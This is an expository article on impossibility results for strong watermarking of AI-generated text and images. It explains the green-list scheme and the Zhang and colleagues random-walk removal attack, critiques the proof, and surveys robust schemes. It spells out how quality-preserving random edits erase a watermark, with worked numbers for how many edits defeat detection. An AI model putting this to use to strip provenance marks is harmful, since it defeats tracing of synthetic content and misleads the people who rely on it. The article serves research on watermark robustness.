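# Random-Walk Impossibility Results for Strong Watermarking of Generative Models

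## What is a watermark on AI output, and what would make one strong?

A watermark on the output of a generative model is a statistical signal that the model's operator plants in text, images or sound using a secret key. Readers and viewers don't notice it, but someone who holds the key can later check where the material came from. Operators want watermarks so they can trace machine-written propaganda, catch students who hand in a chatbot's essay, and keep synthetic text out of the data on which they train later models. Watermarks are in everyday use. Anthropic, for example, began watermarking the output of its chatbot Claude worldwide in August 2026 (Stanciuc, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, 2026).

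In November 2023, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can resist every attacker with limited computing power. How much this result rules out depends on what counts as removing a watermark. The proof uses random walks, a tool from probability theory.

A watermarking scheme consists of a modified model, which plants a signal in its output as it generates, and a detector, which takes the key and an object and tests whether the object carries the mark. This differs from the "AI detectors" sold to schools, which look for traces of machine writing in unmarked text. Those tools have no guaranteed error rate, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that several are biased against people who write English as a second language.

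### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), proposed a scheme for text that researchers still use as a standard reference. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random using these probabilities.

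The program applies the watermark just before the softmax. It feeds the previous token to a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, and uses that number to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The program then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and samples the next token as usual. The split changes at the next position because the preceding token has changed. In this simplest version, anyone who knows the hash function can rebuild the lists. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) describes a version that hashes the last few tokens together with a secret key, so that only the holder of the key can tell green from red.

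The bonus δ has more effect when the model gives many tokens similar probabilities. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, each green token's weight is multiplied by about 7.4. If all tokens were equally likely, the chance of a green one would rise from 50% to 88%. But after "Barack", a model may give "Obama" a probability of 99%. If "Obama" is red and the remaining probability is split evenly between red and green tokens, its probability drops only to about 96%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a harder rule that bans red tokens outright, which would forbid "Obama" about half the time. The softer rule leaves such text nearly intact, but it also leaves hardly any watermark in low-entropy text, where one continuation is far likelier than the others.

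Detection needs the key but not the model. The detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens, and asks how surprising the count would be if the writer had known nothing of the key. Such a writer hits the green list with probability γ at each position. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the measure of surprise is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value:

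z = (G − γT) / √(T γ (1 − γ))

If 150 of 200 tokens are green and γ = 0.5, the expected green count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z = 50 / 7.07 ≈ 7.1. The probability of a fair coin giving 150 or more heads in 200 tosses is less than one in a trillion.

Someone has to decide how large a z-score justifies an accusation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which at this length means at least 129 green tokens. A writer without the key exceeds that threshold with a probability of about 3 in 100,000, so a university that ran 100,000 honest essays through the detector should expect to falsely accuse about three students. Lowering the threshold to 1.645, which corresponds to the 5% level common in statistics, would raise that number to about 5,000.

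A stricter threshold misses more marked text, though the loss can be small in this scheme. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, a fairly small open model, to write about 500 passages of 200 tokens from the openings of news-like articles, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of them passed the threshold of 4. Most of the missed passages had low entropy, typically because the model was repeating human text it had memorised. The detector missed none of the three quarters of passages with the highest entropy.

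### Error rates and access to the detector

The false negative rate is the largest probability, for any model and prompt, that the detector fails to flag an output of the watermarked model. The false positive rate needs more care. Zhang and colleagues fix a prompt x and an output y in advance, draw the key k at random, and require that

Pr[Detect(k, x, y) = 1] ≤ ε_pos

for every x and every y. The randomness lies entirely in the key. No assumption about how people write enters the definition, which is just as well, since nobody knows the distribution of human prose. The bound also covers any text at all that came about without knowledge of the key, whoever or whatever produced it.

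The green-list scheme meets the "every y" requirement only with a precaution. A text that repeats "Barack Obama" a hundred times has 200 tokens, but after the first token they form only two distinct pairs, "Obama" after "Barack" and "Barack" after "Obama". With γ = 0.5, one key in four makes both pairs green, which raises the z-score to about 14 even though no machine wrote the text. The z-score is computed as if the 200 tokens were 200 separate coin tosses, when there were only two. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair once.

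A watermark can have excellent error rates and still be worthless because it is easy to remove. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that ends each answer with a sentence declaring it machine-made, which is easy to detect but also easy to delete. Security therefore needs its own definition, which must first specify what the attacker can see. With public detection, anyone can run the detector, so an attacker can keep editing the text and checking the result. With secret-key detection, only the key holder can run it, so the attacker can't check whether an edit worked. The green-list scheme allows either arrangement. Zhang and colleagues aim their proof at the secret-key case because it is harder for an attacker. They also let the detector see the prompt and let the watermark's designer use the inner workings of the model. These concessions to the defender make the impossibility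 result stronger.

### Weak marks, strong marks and the essay with the same grade

A weak watermark need only survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. The green-list scheme does well by this standard. Suppose an attacker takes 1,000 tokens, all green, and replaces 200 of them. Each replacement lowers the green count by at most two, because it changes one token and the green list for the next. Even an attacker who knows the lists and chooses the best replacements leaves 600 green tokens, for a z-score of 6.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that erasing the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more.

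A strong watermark is one that no computationally bounded attacker can erase, by any kind of change, without significantly reducing the output's quality. The attacker may query the watermarked model and run other programs, but Edelman, Zhang and Barak specify in *Watermarking in the Sand* (2023) that the attacker has no access to the internals of another model of comparable ability. With that access the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could have the other model write the answer.

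European law requires something short of this. Since 2 August 2026 (2 December for systems already on the market), Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI output using methods that are "robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) commits its signatories to using marks that withstand ordinary processing, including paraphrasing, and to assessing how well they resist deliberate removal, again as far as technically feasible.

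Zhang and colleagues measure loss of quality with a function Q, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a response y answers a prompt x, regardless of who wrote it. They reject closeness to the original text, the measure suggested by earlier attacks, which mostly tried to reword a text while preserving its meaning. A student who has asked a model for an essay could just as well use a different essay on the same topic that would earn the same grade, so the attack need not produce a paraphrase. The attacker receives x and a marked response y and returns a response y′. The attack succeeds if the detector does not flag y′ and Q(x, y′) is at least Q(x, y). A looser version allows a small drop in quality.

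There is a technical as well as a practical reason to judge the attacker's output by how well it fits the prompt rather than by how close it stays to the original. Under this standard, the attacker can change whatever the model was free to choose. If the prompt asks for a story, the model can put a watermark in the characters' names or appearance, and perhaps no rewording that keeps those details would remove it. An attacker who only has to fit the prompt can change them. If the prompt dictates the names, the model cannot use them to carry a signal, and the attacker cannot change them either.

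The measure assumes that the prompt expresses everything the attacker wants. That seems right for the student, and for a propagandist who needs some plausible article about an invented event. It fits less well for someone who has picked one picture out of fifty and wants to publish that one. Adding the extra wishes to the prompt shrinks the set of acceptable answers, which leaves the attacker fewer alternatives. A proof that an attacker can always find an equally good answer would not show that the attacker can keep the original one. Zhang and colleagues consider weak watermarks useful for tracing a precise text or image.

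All these definitions concern output marks, which the detector looks for in what a model produces. A weight mark is in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is usually meant to show that somebody has copied the model. An examiner checks for one by inspecting the network or querying it. The type of mark depends on whether the detector tests the output or the model, not on how the mark got there. Stable Signature, for example, fine-tunes part of an image generator, but it makes an output mark because its detector examines the images. Results about output marks don't necessarily carry over to weight marks.

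### Random walks

Suppose an essay has three versions, A, B and C, that deserve the same grade. A single small edit can convert between A and B or between B and C, but not between A and C. These versions and edits form a graph of three points and two links. A random walk on this graph moves between points with fixed transition probabilities. At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it moves to B if it is at A or C, and to either A or C with equal probability (1/4 each overall) if it is at B.

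If the walk starts at A, its whereabouts after a few steps are as follows.

| Steps | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Distance from (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.258 | 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.008 |

The probabilities approach 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the stationary distribution, which another step leaves unchanged. B is twice as likely as either of the others because the walk can enter it from both sides. The last column shows the distance between the walk's current distribution and the stationary one, measured as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event.

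The mixing time is the number of steps after which this distance falls below a chosen tolerance from every starting point. Here it is six steps for a tolerance of 1%. The distance halves with each step after the first, a rate determined by the eigenvalues of the table of transition probabilities, which are 1, 1/2 and 0. The spectral gap is one minus the second-largest absolute eigenvalue, or 1/2 in this example. A larger gap means faster mixing.

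A walk must have two properties to converge from every starting point. One is aperiodicity, which means that the walk doesn't cycle through groups of points in a fixed order. If the walk could never stay put, then starting from A it would be at B after every odd number of steps and at A or C after every even number, so the probabilities would keep alternating and never converge. In a connected graph, a single point where the walk can stay put is enough to make it aperiodic.

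The other is irreducibility, which means the walk must be able to get from every point to every other. Suppose the essay has four versions, with A and B arguing for a claim and C and D arguing against it. Edits easily turn A into B or C into D, but the only way to switch sides is an edit between B and C, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step from either version. The graph is irreducible, but a walk that starts at A spends about half its time at B, so it needs about 2,000 steps on average to cross. Without that link, the walk would never cross, and its final position would reveal which side it started on, however long it ran.

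Two remarks in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues could mislead a reader. The first describes an irreducible graph as one with no leaf nodes, but a graph made of two separate triangles has no leaf nodes and is not irreducible. The second gives a formula for the stationary distribution of any weighted directed graph, dividing each point's total outgoing weight by the sum over all points. With transition probabilities as weights, the formula would assign one third to each of the three versions above, but a single step changes that distribution, so it is not stationary. The formula holds when each link has the same weight in both directions. Their main argument requires a stationary distribution that is unique and independent of the key, and a walk long enough to come close to it, but it does not require this formula. The key enters the walk only through the marked text from which the attacker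 starts, and after the mixing time the final version is nearly independent of that text.

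## How does the random-walk argument show that a watermark can be erased?

In the attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker starts with a watermarked text of acceptable quality and repeatedly makes random changes to it, rejecting any that make it worse than the original. After enough rounds, the text hardly depends on the original, so the detector should be no more likely to flag it than a text written without the key.

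### The two oracles and the graph

In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a device that answers one kind of question. A theorem about an attacker with an oracle holds no matter how the oracle works, but it does not establish that anything in the real world can do the oracle's job. Zhang and colleagues give their attacker two oracles.

The quality oracle returns Q(x, y) for any prompt x and response y that the attacker submits. The perturbation oracle, P, takes a prompt and a response and returns a randomly changed response. P is ε_pert-preserving if, for every x and every y,

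Pr[Q(x, P(x, y)) ≥ Q(x, y)] ≥ ε_pert

The constant ε_pert can be small. A P that spoils the text 99 times in 100 still meets the condition with ε_pert = 0.01, and only makes the attack slower. But a P that always returns the text unchanged also meets the condition, and it never removes the watermark. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption about which texts repeated changes can reach, which is stated in terms of the high-quality graph.

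For a prompt x and a threshold q, the points of the graph G(x, q) are all the responses that score at least q, including those that nobody has ever written. An arrow runs from one response to another if P can turn the first into the second in a single call, and its weight is the probability that P does so. Raising q removes points and every arrow that touches them. The prompt, the threshold, the quality function and P completely determine the graph, so it does not depend on the key.

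### The attack

The attacker receives a prompt x and a marked response y₀ and proceeds as follows.

1. Ask the quality oracle for the score of y₀ and call it q₀.
2. Ask P for a changed version of the current text.
3. Score the changed version. If it reaches q₀, make it the current text and add one to a counter. If it doesn't, keep the current text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until P has answered t times. Hand in the current text if the counter has reached the mixing time, and otherwise report failure.

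Step 3 always compares the new score with the original one, so a text that starts at 0.80 may rise to 0.86 and later fall to 0.81. If the attacker instead rejected every change that made the current text worse, the walk could never return to a lower score, and the graph would not be irreducible. The simplified proof in the main text of Zhang and colleagues' paper has this problem. It assumes that P never lowers quality, which is compatible with irreducibility only if all the responses in the graph have the same score. The full proof in the appendix drops that assumption.

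The attacker does not need to know the key or the type of watermark. The same procedure works against every scheme, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the attacker universal. The attacker needs only an upper bound on the mixing time, to know when to stop.

### The success formula

Theorem 6, the full version of the result, assumes that the watermark has false positive rate ε_pos, that P is ε_pert-preserving, and that the graph G(x, q) is irreducible and aperiodic for every threshold q between some value q_min and 1. The last assumption ensures that a long walk on the graph converges to a unique stationary distribution.

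Some marked responses may be very poor, so Zhang and colleagues use q_min to avoid making assumptions about the graph around them. For each model and prompt, they take the v-th percentile of the marked response's quality across all keys and all random choices of the model. The smallest of these percentiles is q_min.

Let T be the longest mixing time of any of the graphs, for a tolerance ε_dist. An attacker who calls P t times then succeeds with a probability of at least

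(1 − v/100) × (1 − ε_pos) × (1 − ε_dist) × Pr[Bin(t, ε_pert) ≥ T]

where Bin(t, ε_pert) is the number of heads in t tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε_pert. Success means that the detector does not flag the final text and that its quality is at least q₀. Three lemmas supply the first factor and the last two, and the definition of the false positive rate supplies the other.

#### Lemma 1: the starting text is good enough

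The marked response scores at least q_min with probability at least 1 − v/100. This is almost the definition of a percentile, but the published definition needs a small correction. Zhang and colleagues take the percentile of the set of scores that can occur, ignoring how often each one does. Suppose marked responses score 0.2 nine times in ten, and 0.8 or 0.9 the rest of the time. The middle value of the set {0.2, 0.8, 0.9} is 0.8, but only one response in ten scores at least 0.8. The lemma holds if the percentile accounts for how often each score occurs, which makes the median 0.2 in this example. This is presumably what Zhang and colleagues meant.

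#### Lemma 2: enough changes pass the quality check

Each call to P produces an acceptable change with probability at least ε_pert. The current text always scores at least q₀, so a change that preserves its quality also meets the original threshold. The attacker fails at this stage only if fewer than T of the t changes pass.

Suppose the mixing time T is 500 and the probability ε_pert that a change preserves quality is 1/2. With 1,000 calls, the attacker expects 500 accepted changes but reaches that number only about 51% of the time. With 1,100 calls, the expected number is 550 and the standard deviation is √(1,100 × 1/2 × 1/2) ≈ 16.6. A count below 500 would be about three standard deviations too low, so the attacker has enough accepted changes about 99.9% of the time. If only one change in ten preserved quality, the same confidence would take about 5,700 calls. In Theorem 2, the simpler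 version in the main text, the number of calls grows in proportion to T/ε_pert.

The paper states Lemma 2 as an equality, but because ε_pert is a minimum, the binomial formula gives a lower bound on the attacker's chances, which is all the theorem requires.

#### Lemma 3: the final text follows the stationary distribution

Suppose that the starting text scored at least q_min and that enough changes were accepted. Because the attacker discards any change that brings the score below q₀, the attack is a random walk on the graph G(x, q₀). After T steps, the distribution of the current text is within ε_dist of the stationary distribution, wherever the walk began. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) describes the final text as behaving, with probability at least 1 − ε_dist, as if it were drawn from the stationary distribution. The paper also tests whether real attacks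 get that far, which the theorem assumes.

The lemma contains a minor counting error. Its mixing time is measured in accepted changes, but the attacker stops after a fixed number of calls, including rejected ones. Suppose there are only two acceptable texts, A and B, and an accepted change leads to either with equal probability. Nine in ten changes proposed at A pass the quality check, but only one in ten proposed at B do. After many accepted changes, the walk is equally likely to be at A or B, but after many calls it is at B 90% of the time, because most changes proposed there are rejected. The attacker can remove the discrepancy by stopping at the T-th accepted change. Alternatively, the proof can count every call as a step, including rejected ones, and use the stationary distribution and mixing time of that slower walk. The error is harmless because, for a given threshold, neither walk's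 stationary distribution depends on the key.

#### Putting the pieces together

The final text scores at least q₀ because the attacker never accepted a text that scored lower. According to Zhang and colleagues, its distribution does not depend on the key, so the detector flags it with probability at most ε_pos, apart from the small error ε_dist. Multiplying the four factors gives the success formula.

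### Where the 9/20 comes from

Corollary 1 puts numbers into the theorem. For a false positive rate of 1/10 and a P that preserves quality half the time, Zhang and colleagues obtain a success probability of about 9/20. They set v = 50, which makes q_min a median, and they let the walk run long enough for the last two factors to be almost 1. That leaves

(1 − 50/100) × (1 − 1/10) = 1/2 × 9/10 = 9/20

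The factor of one half appears because, with v = 50, the theorem assumes a well-behaved graph only for thresholds from the median upwards. It therefore guarantees nothing when the marked response falls below the median. The attack may work just as well on those responses, so the factor does not imply that the attack fails more often than it succeeds. Most prompts will also have more than half of their responses above q_min, because q_min is the smallest of the medians over all models and prompts.

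Stronger assumptions give a better guarantee. If the graph behaves well for all but the worst 5% of marked responses, then with the walk from the earlier example and ε_dist = 0.01, the success probability is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999, or about 85%. With q_min = 0, the limit is 90%. In general, no attacker can expect to beat 1 − ε_pos, because the detector may flag a fraction ε_pos of texts unrelated to the key.

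### A threshold that can depend on the key

One step of the proof does not hold as written, because the attacker's quality threshold q₀ can depend on the key. The final text follows the stationary distribution of G(x, q₀), and Zhang and colleagues argue that this distribution is independent of the key because P's behaviour was fixed before the operator drew the key. That is true for any threshold chosen in advance, but q₀ is the quality of the marked response, which depends on the key. If some keys lead to better responses than others, both q₀ and the distribution of the final text carry information about the key. The false positive rate covers only texts that are independent of the key, so it no longer applies.

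This point seems to be missing from published discussion of the theorem. Harel-Canada and colleagues dispute the assumptions about mixing, connectivity and the quality oracle, but they repeat the claim that the stationary distribution depends only on P and is therefore independent of the watermarking scheme.

In an artificial example of how much can go wrong, quality has 1,000 grades, from 0.001 to 1, and texts become ten times rarer with each higher grade. The key is a random grade. The watermarked model always outputs a text of that grade, and the detector flags only texts of that grade. Any given text matches the key with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the false positive rate is 0.1%. The detector never misses a marked text.

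Now run the attack on a marked text of grade 400. The walk moves among the texts of grade 400 and above. If its stationary distribution is uniform, the share of grade-400 texts in it is

1 / (1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + …) = 0.9

so the final text has grade 400 with a probability of 90%, and the detector flags it. The same happens at practically every other grade. The proof promises that the attack will escape detection 99.9% of the time, give or take the mixing error, when in fact it escapes about 10% of the time.

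Such a walk can satisfy the theorem's other assumptions. Suppose P returns a random text of the same grade half of the time, one from the next grade down 40% of the time, one from the next grade up 4% of the time, and otherwise the same text. If there is no grade to move to, P also returns the same text. Each grade has ten times as many texts as the grade above it, so P moves between any two neighbouring texts with equal probability in each direction, and the uniform distribution is stationary. More than half of the changes preserve quality. The graph is irreducible and aperiodic at every threshold, and even from the top grade the walk drifts down to the bottom in about 2,800 calls.

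The example breaks the proof, since a theorem about all watermarks has to cover even unrealistic ones, but it doesn't give anyone a strong watermark. An attacker who guessed how the scheme worked could keep the first text that scores one grade higher than the original, which P would supply within 100 calls about 98% of the time. Nobody would sell a model whose key gives most customers terrible answers, either. In realistic schemes, the quality of the output probably reveals very little about the key. In the green-list scheme, for instance, an unlucky key may put the best words for some prompt on the red list, but many other keys would lower the score by about as much.

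#### Fixing the threshold in advance

The simplest repair is for the attacker to choose the threshold before seeing the marked response. A student who needs a score of 0.80 can run the walk over the set of essays that score at least 0.80, whatever score the chatbot's essay received. The stationary distribution is then independent of the key, and the last step of the proof holds.

The attack can lower quality somewhat, so an essay that scored 0.83 may score 0.80 afterward. The repaired theorem therefore fits the looser definition of a successful attack, which permits a loss of up to some constant γ. It requires that marked responses nearly always score between the chosen threshold and γ above it. If their quality varies a lot, no single threshold meets this requirement.

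#### Rounding to coarse grades

When quality varies more, an attacker can choose L thresholds in advance, score the marked response, and use the highest threshold that the score reaches. The choice of threshold may still depend on the key, but it has limited influence.

Suppose we draw one text from each of the L stationary distributions before the operator draws the key. The detector flags each text with probability at most ε_pos, so it flags at least one of them with probability at most L × ε_pos. Once the walk has mixed, the attacker's final text is distributed like one of these L texts. Even if the key determines which one, and it is the worst one for the attacker, the detector flags the final text with probability at most L × ε_pos plus the mixing error.

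In the example with 1,000 grades, the original attack in effect uses L = 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%, which rules out nothing. If the attacker instead rounds down to one of ten thresholds spaced 100 grades apart, the bound falls to 10 × 0.1% = 1%. The actual figure is also about 1%, because most of the texts the walk can reach are at or near the threshold grade, and the key's grade is rarely in that range. The attacker loses at most 99 grades, or just under 0.1 on the quality scale.

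The repair weakens the result only slightly for detectors that people might use. Against the green-list detector, with its false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, an attacker who uses 100 evenly spaced grades loses at most 0.01 in quality and raises the probability of being flagged to at most 0.3%. The ways of failing may be connected, so it is safest to add their probabilities. If the worst 5% of marked responses lie outside the assumptions, the mixing error is 1% and the walk falls short of accepted changes 0.1% of the time, the attack still succeeds at least 93.6% of the time. With Corollary 1's false positive rate of 1/10, however, ten grades are enough to make the bound useless. If the quality function already has only a few possible values, such as marks from 1 to 5, the bound holds with no loss of quality.

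#### Watermarks that leave quality alone

The original proof works, up to a small error, for undetectable watermarks if quality is easy to compute and comes in a moderate number of grades. A scheme is undetectable if nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish marked outputs from unmarked ones, even after collecting many outputs made with the same key. If some keys produced noticeably better or worse responses, an observer could distinguish them from unmarked ones by scoring a large sample. So q₀ can reveal almost nothing about the key.

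*CLUE-MARK* (2024), which proposes a watermark for image generators, uses the same connection between undetectability and quality to prove an impossibility result without a random walk. It counts two sets of images as equal in quality if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. If the watermark is undetectable, images made with different keys are therefore equal in quality. A perfectly robust detector would have to accept any replacement of equal quality, including an image made with someone else's key, but a detector with a low false positive rate must reject that image. No watermark can therefore be undetectable and perfectly robust while keeping both false positives and false negatives low. The argument is much shorter than Zhang and colleagues' because it does not need to show how an attacker would obtain the replacement.

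A weaker property, which designers often call distortion-freeness, is not enough. It requires only that the outputs look unmarked on average over all keys. *SimpleMark* (2026) gives an extreme example in which there are N possible outputs and each key forces the model to produce one particular output. Averaged over the keys, every output is equally likely, exactly as in the unmarked model. But anyone who knows the key can predict the output with certainty, and an unrelated output matches the key with probability only 1/N. The scheme that defeated the proof works the same way, except that each key determines a quality grade instead of an output.

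### Why provably robust watermarks can still exist

Cryptographers have proved several watermarks robust, both before and after the impossibility theorem. These proofs don't conflict with the theorem because they all restrict what the attacker may do. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that several schemes qualify as weak watermarks. A random walk starts with changes that such a watermark can survive, but the changes accumulate, and nothing keeps them within the limits that the robustness proof assumes.

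For example, suppose a response is a string of 200 bits and all such strings are equally good. At each step, the attacker picks a position at random and replaces its bit with a fresh coin toss. After 50 steps, about 22 bits differ from the original on average. After some 1,200 steps, the attacker has typically replaced every bit at least once. The string is then completely random and differs from the original in about 100 places, give or take 7. A watermark guaranteed to survive any 80 changes therefore remains detectable after 50 steps, but the guarantee typically no longer applies after 1,200.

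In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who alters each symbol of a coded message independently. They proved that the watermark stops being reliably detectable when the share of altered symbols reaches 1 − 1/q, where q is the number of symbols in the alphabet. For a binary alphabet, this is one half. Replacing a symbol with a random one changes it with exactly this probability, because the new symbol matches the old one 1/q of the time. If the attacker replaces every symbol this way, the message carries no trace of the key, so a detector with a low false positive rate will rarely flag it.

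Below the critical share, robust detection is possible. For example, a detector can store a secret random string of 10,000 bits and flag any string that matches it in clearly more than half of the positions. If an attacker flips 45% of the bits at random, about 5,500 still match. An unrelated string matches in about 5,000 positions, with a standard deviation of 50, so the attacked string's match count is about ten standard deviations higher.

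Unlike the random-walk theorem, the result of Francati and colleagues gives a specific threshold and needs no oracles. But it does not account for quality, and an attacker who scrambles half of the symbols may ruin the output. How much that matters depends on the medium. Francati and colleagues tested an image watermark that hides its code in the signs of the random numbers from which the generator starts. Cropping and resizing the image left it looking much the same but flipped about half of the signs, more than the code could correct, and so erased the watermark. For a text scheme that uses tokens directly as its symbols, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the critical share is 99.998%. The coding limit therefore hardly constrains the designer of such a scheme, and only an attack that preserves quality is a serious threat.

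For text, *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves that a watermark can be undetectable and survive any edits to a limited share of the output, as long as the model has enough freedom in choosing each token. The proof of undetectability relies on a cryptographic assumption. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the guaranteed share is α⁷, where α is a parameter that also sets how much entropy the text must have. For a model that writes in bits, the entropy requirement keeps α below 1/8, so α⁷ is less than one in two million. A random walk would change more of the text than that almost immediately.

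A more recent proof allows the attacker extra information without contradicting the theorem. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, study image generators that turn a list of random numbers, called a latent, into a picture. Their scheme hides a code in the signs of these numbers, then applies two secret rotations to the list, one permanent and one new for each image. To check a picture, the detector estimates its latent and undoes the rotations.

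Lee and Chang's attacker may collect many marked and unmarked samples and send the detector a large batch of queries, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker never sees the detector. Lee and Chang's attacker then receives a fresh marked latent and may add a change up to a fixed length budget. Assuming the cryptographic components are secure, Lee and Chang prove that no efficient attacker does noticeably better than someone who adds pure random noise with a budget √2 times as large. The idea is that the secret rotation spreads any targeted change evenly over the signs, so the attacker can't aim at the weak spots. In a test on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, a targeted attack with a budget of 30 removed the basic version of the mark in 8% of cases, the same rate as random noise.

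A budget of 30 keeps the attacker close to the original. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, a latent has 16,384 numbers, and two independent latents are typically about 181 apart. An attacker who will accept any good picture for the same prompt would normally end up about that far away. The random-walk attack has no distance limit, and it changes the picture itself, for example by repainting small squares one at a time with a different model. Lee and Chang prove security only for changes to the latent. Their proof excludes attacks that exploit the step from picture back to latent, and they test those attacks only by experiment.

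## How many edits does the walk need, and must the text forget its origin?

The attack comes with a guarantee only if the attacker continues until the walk has mixed. The theorem doesn't say how many steps that takes for a real text. Instead, Zhang and colleagues give a general bound on the mixing time:

t_mix(ε_dist) ≤ C × 1/(1 − g) × ln(1 / (π_min × ε_dist))

Here g is the second-largest absolute eigenvalue of the transition matrix, so 1 − g is the spectral gap. π_min is the stationary probability of the rarest text in the graph, ε_dist is the tolerated distance from the stationary distribution, and C is a constant that does not depend on the graph.

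In the long run, each step shrinks the distance by a factor of about g, so 1/(1 − g) steps cut it to roughly 37% of its value. The logarithm is the number of such cuts the walk needs. It contains π_min because the walk may start far from the stationary distribution, at a text that distribution almost never produces. The absolute value matters because a walk that alternates forever between two groups of texts has an eigenvalue of −1. Its gap is therefore zero, and the bound correctly gives no finite mixing time.

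For the essay with three versions, the gap is 1/2 and the rarest version has a stationary probability of 1/4. With C = 1 and a tolerance of 1%, the bound is 2 × ln 400, or about 12 steps, which is twice the true mixing time.

### Where the bound breaks down

Zhang and colleagues state the bound for every irreducible and aperiodic directed graph, but it is a standard result only for reversible walks and can be badly wrong for others. A walk is reversible if, once it has reached its stationary distribution, it moves from any text A to any text B as often as from B to A.

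Suppose an essay has 1,000 equally good versions, numbered 1 to 1,000. From version i, the walk moves up to version i + 1 with probability i/(i + 1), and otherwise jumps to a random version from 1 to i. From version 1,000, it jumps to a random version. If the walk starts at version 1, then after k steps it is equally likely to be at any version from 1 to k + 1. It therefore needs 989 steps to come within 1% of the uniform stationary distribution. But every eigenvalue except the first is 0, so the spectral gap is 1 and the bound is only C × ln 100,000, or about 11.5 × C. No constant C makes the bound hold for every number of versions, because doubling that number doubles the mixing time but adds only 0.7 to the logarithm.

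Real text editing need not be reversible. A language model might often turn formal sentences into plain ones, plain ones into short ones, and short ones into formal ones, but rarely make the reverse changes. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies a rewriting process that is reversible by design. At each step, the process picks a sentence at random and draws a replacement using the probabilities that a scoring model gives to the resulting texts. It then accepts or rejects the replacement by a rule that treats each change and its reverse alike. A fixed quality threshold is such a rule, since both texts must meet it. The quality check in the random-walk attack therefore preserves reversibility, but the way the attacker generates changes may break it.

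The stationary formula in Zhang and colleagues' appendix, which fails for the essay with three versions, can also distort the mixing bound through π_min. Suppose a text has 200 independent choices between two words, A and B, and at each choice the walk is twice as likely to move from A to B as from B to A. Each choice is then B two thirds of the time, so π_min, the probability of the rarest text (A in every place), is (1/3)^200. The formula instead gives every text a probability of (1/2)^200, which is far larger.

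The main theorem still holds, because it requires only that a mixing time exists, and every irreducible and aperiodic walk on a finite graph has one. The full theorem uses the eigenvalue formula to set the length of the attack, but it can use the mixing time itself instead. In practice, though, the attacker then has no general formula for when to stop. Even for a reversible walk, the eigenvalue formula would be hard to use because, as Harel-Canada and colleagues point out, the table of transition probabilities for real text is far too large for anyone to compute its eigenvalues.

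### A text with 200 choices

The random walk on 200 bits from the previous section can be worked out in full. Each bit represents a choice between two equally suitable words, such as "big" and "large". One word in each pair is green and the other red, and the colours don't depend on the neighbouring words, which simplifies the green-list scheme. The watermarked model chose the green word 150 times, for a z-score of 7.07. At each step, the attacker picks one of the 200 places at random and tosses a coin to choose its word.

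After k steps, the attacker has left any given place untouched with probability (1 − 1/200)^k = 0.995^k. The expected number of green words is therefore 100 + 50 × 0.995^k, and the expected z-score is 7.07 × 0.995^k. The same factor determines how much the text still resembles the original.

| Steps | Expected z-score | Chance of a z-score of 4 or more | Expected matches with the original | Chance of identifying the original |
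|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| 114 | 3.99 | about 50% | 156 | nearly 100% |
| 291 | 1.64 | 0.7% | 123 | 99% |
| 530 | 0.50 | 0.02% | 107 | 76% |
| 1,260 | 0.01 | 0.003% | 100 | 51% |

The last column describes a simple test of origin. An examiner compares the changed text with two candidates, the true original and an unrelated text that differs from the original in 100 places, and chooses the candidate with more matches.

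After 114 steps, the expected z-score is below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. After 291 steps, it is below even the lenient threshold of 1.645. The text then still matches its original in about 123 places, compared with 100 for an unrelated text, and the examiner identifies the right original 99% of the time. Mixing is therefore sufficient but not necessary for erasing the watermark.

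Full mixing takes much longer. A common estimate for walks of this kind, half of n × ln n for n choices, gives about 530 steps. At that point, the distance from the stationary distribution is about 0.38, midway through its decline. It falls to 0.01 after about 1,260 steps.

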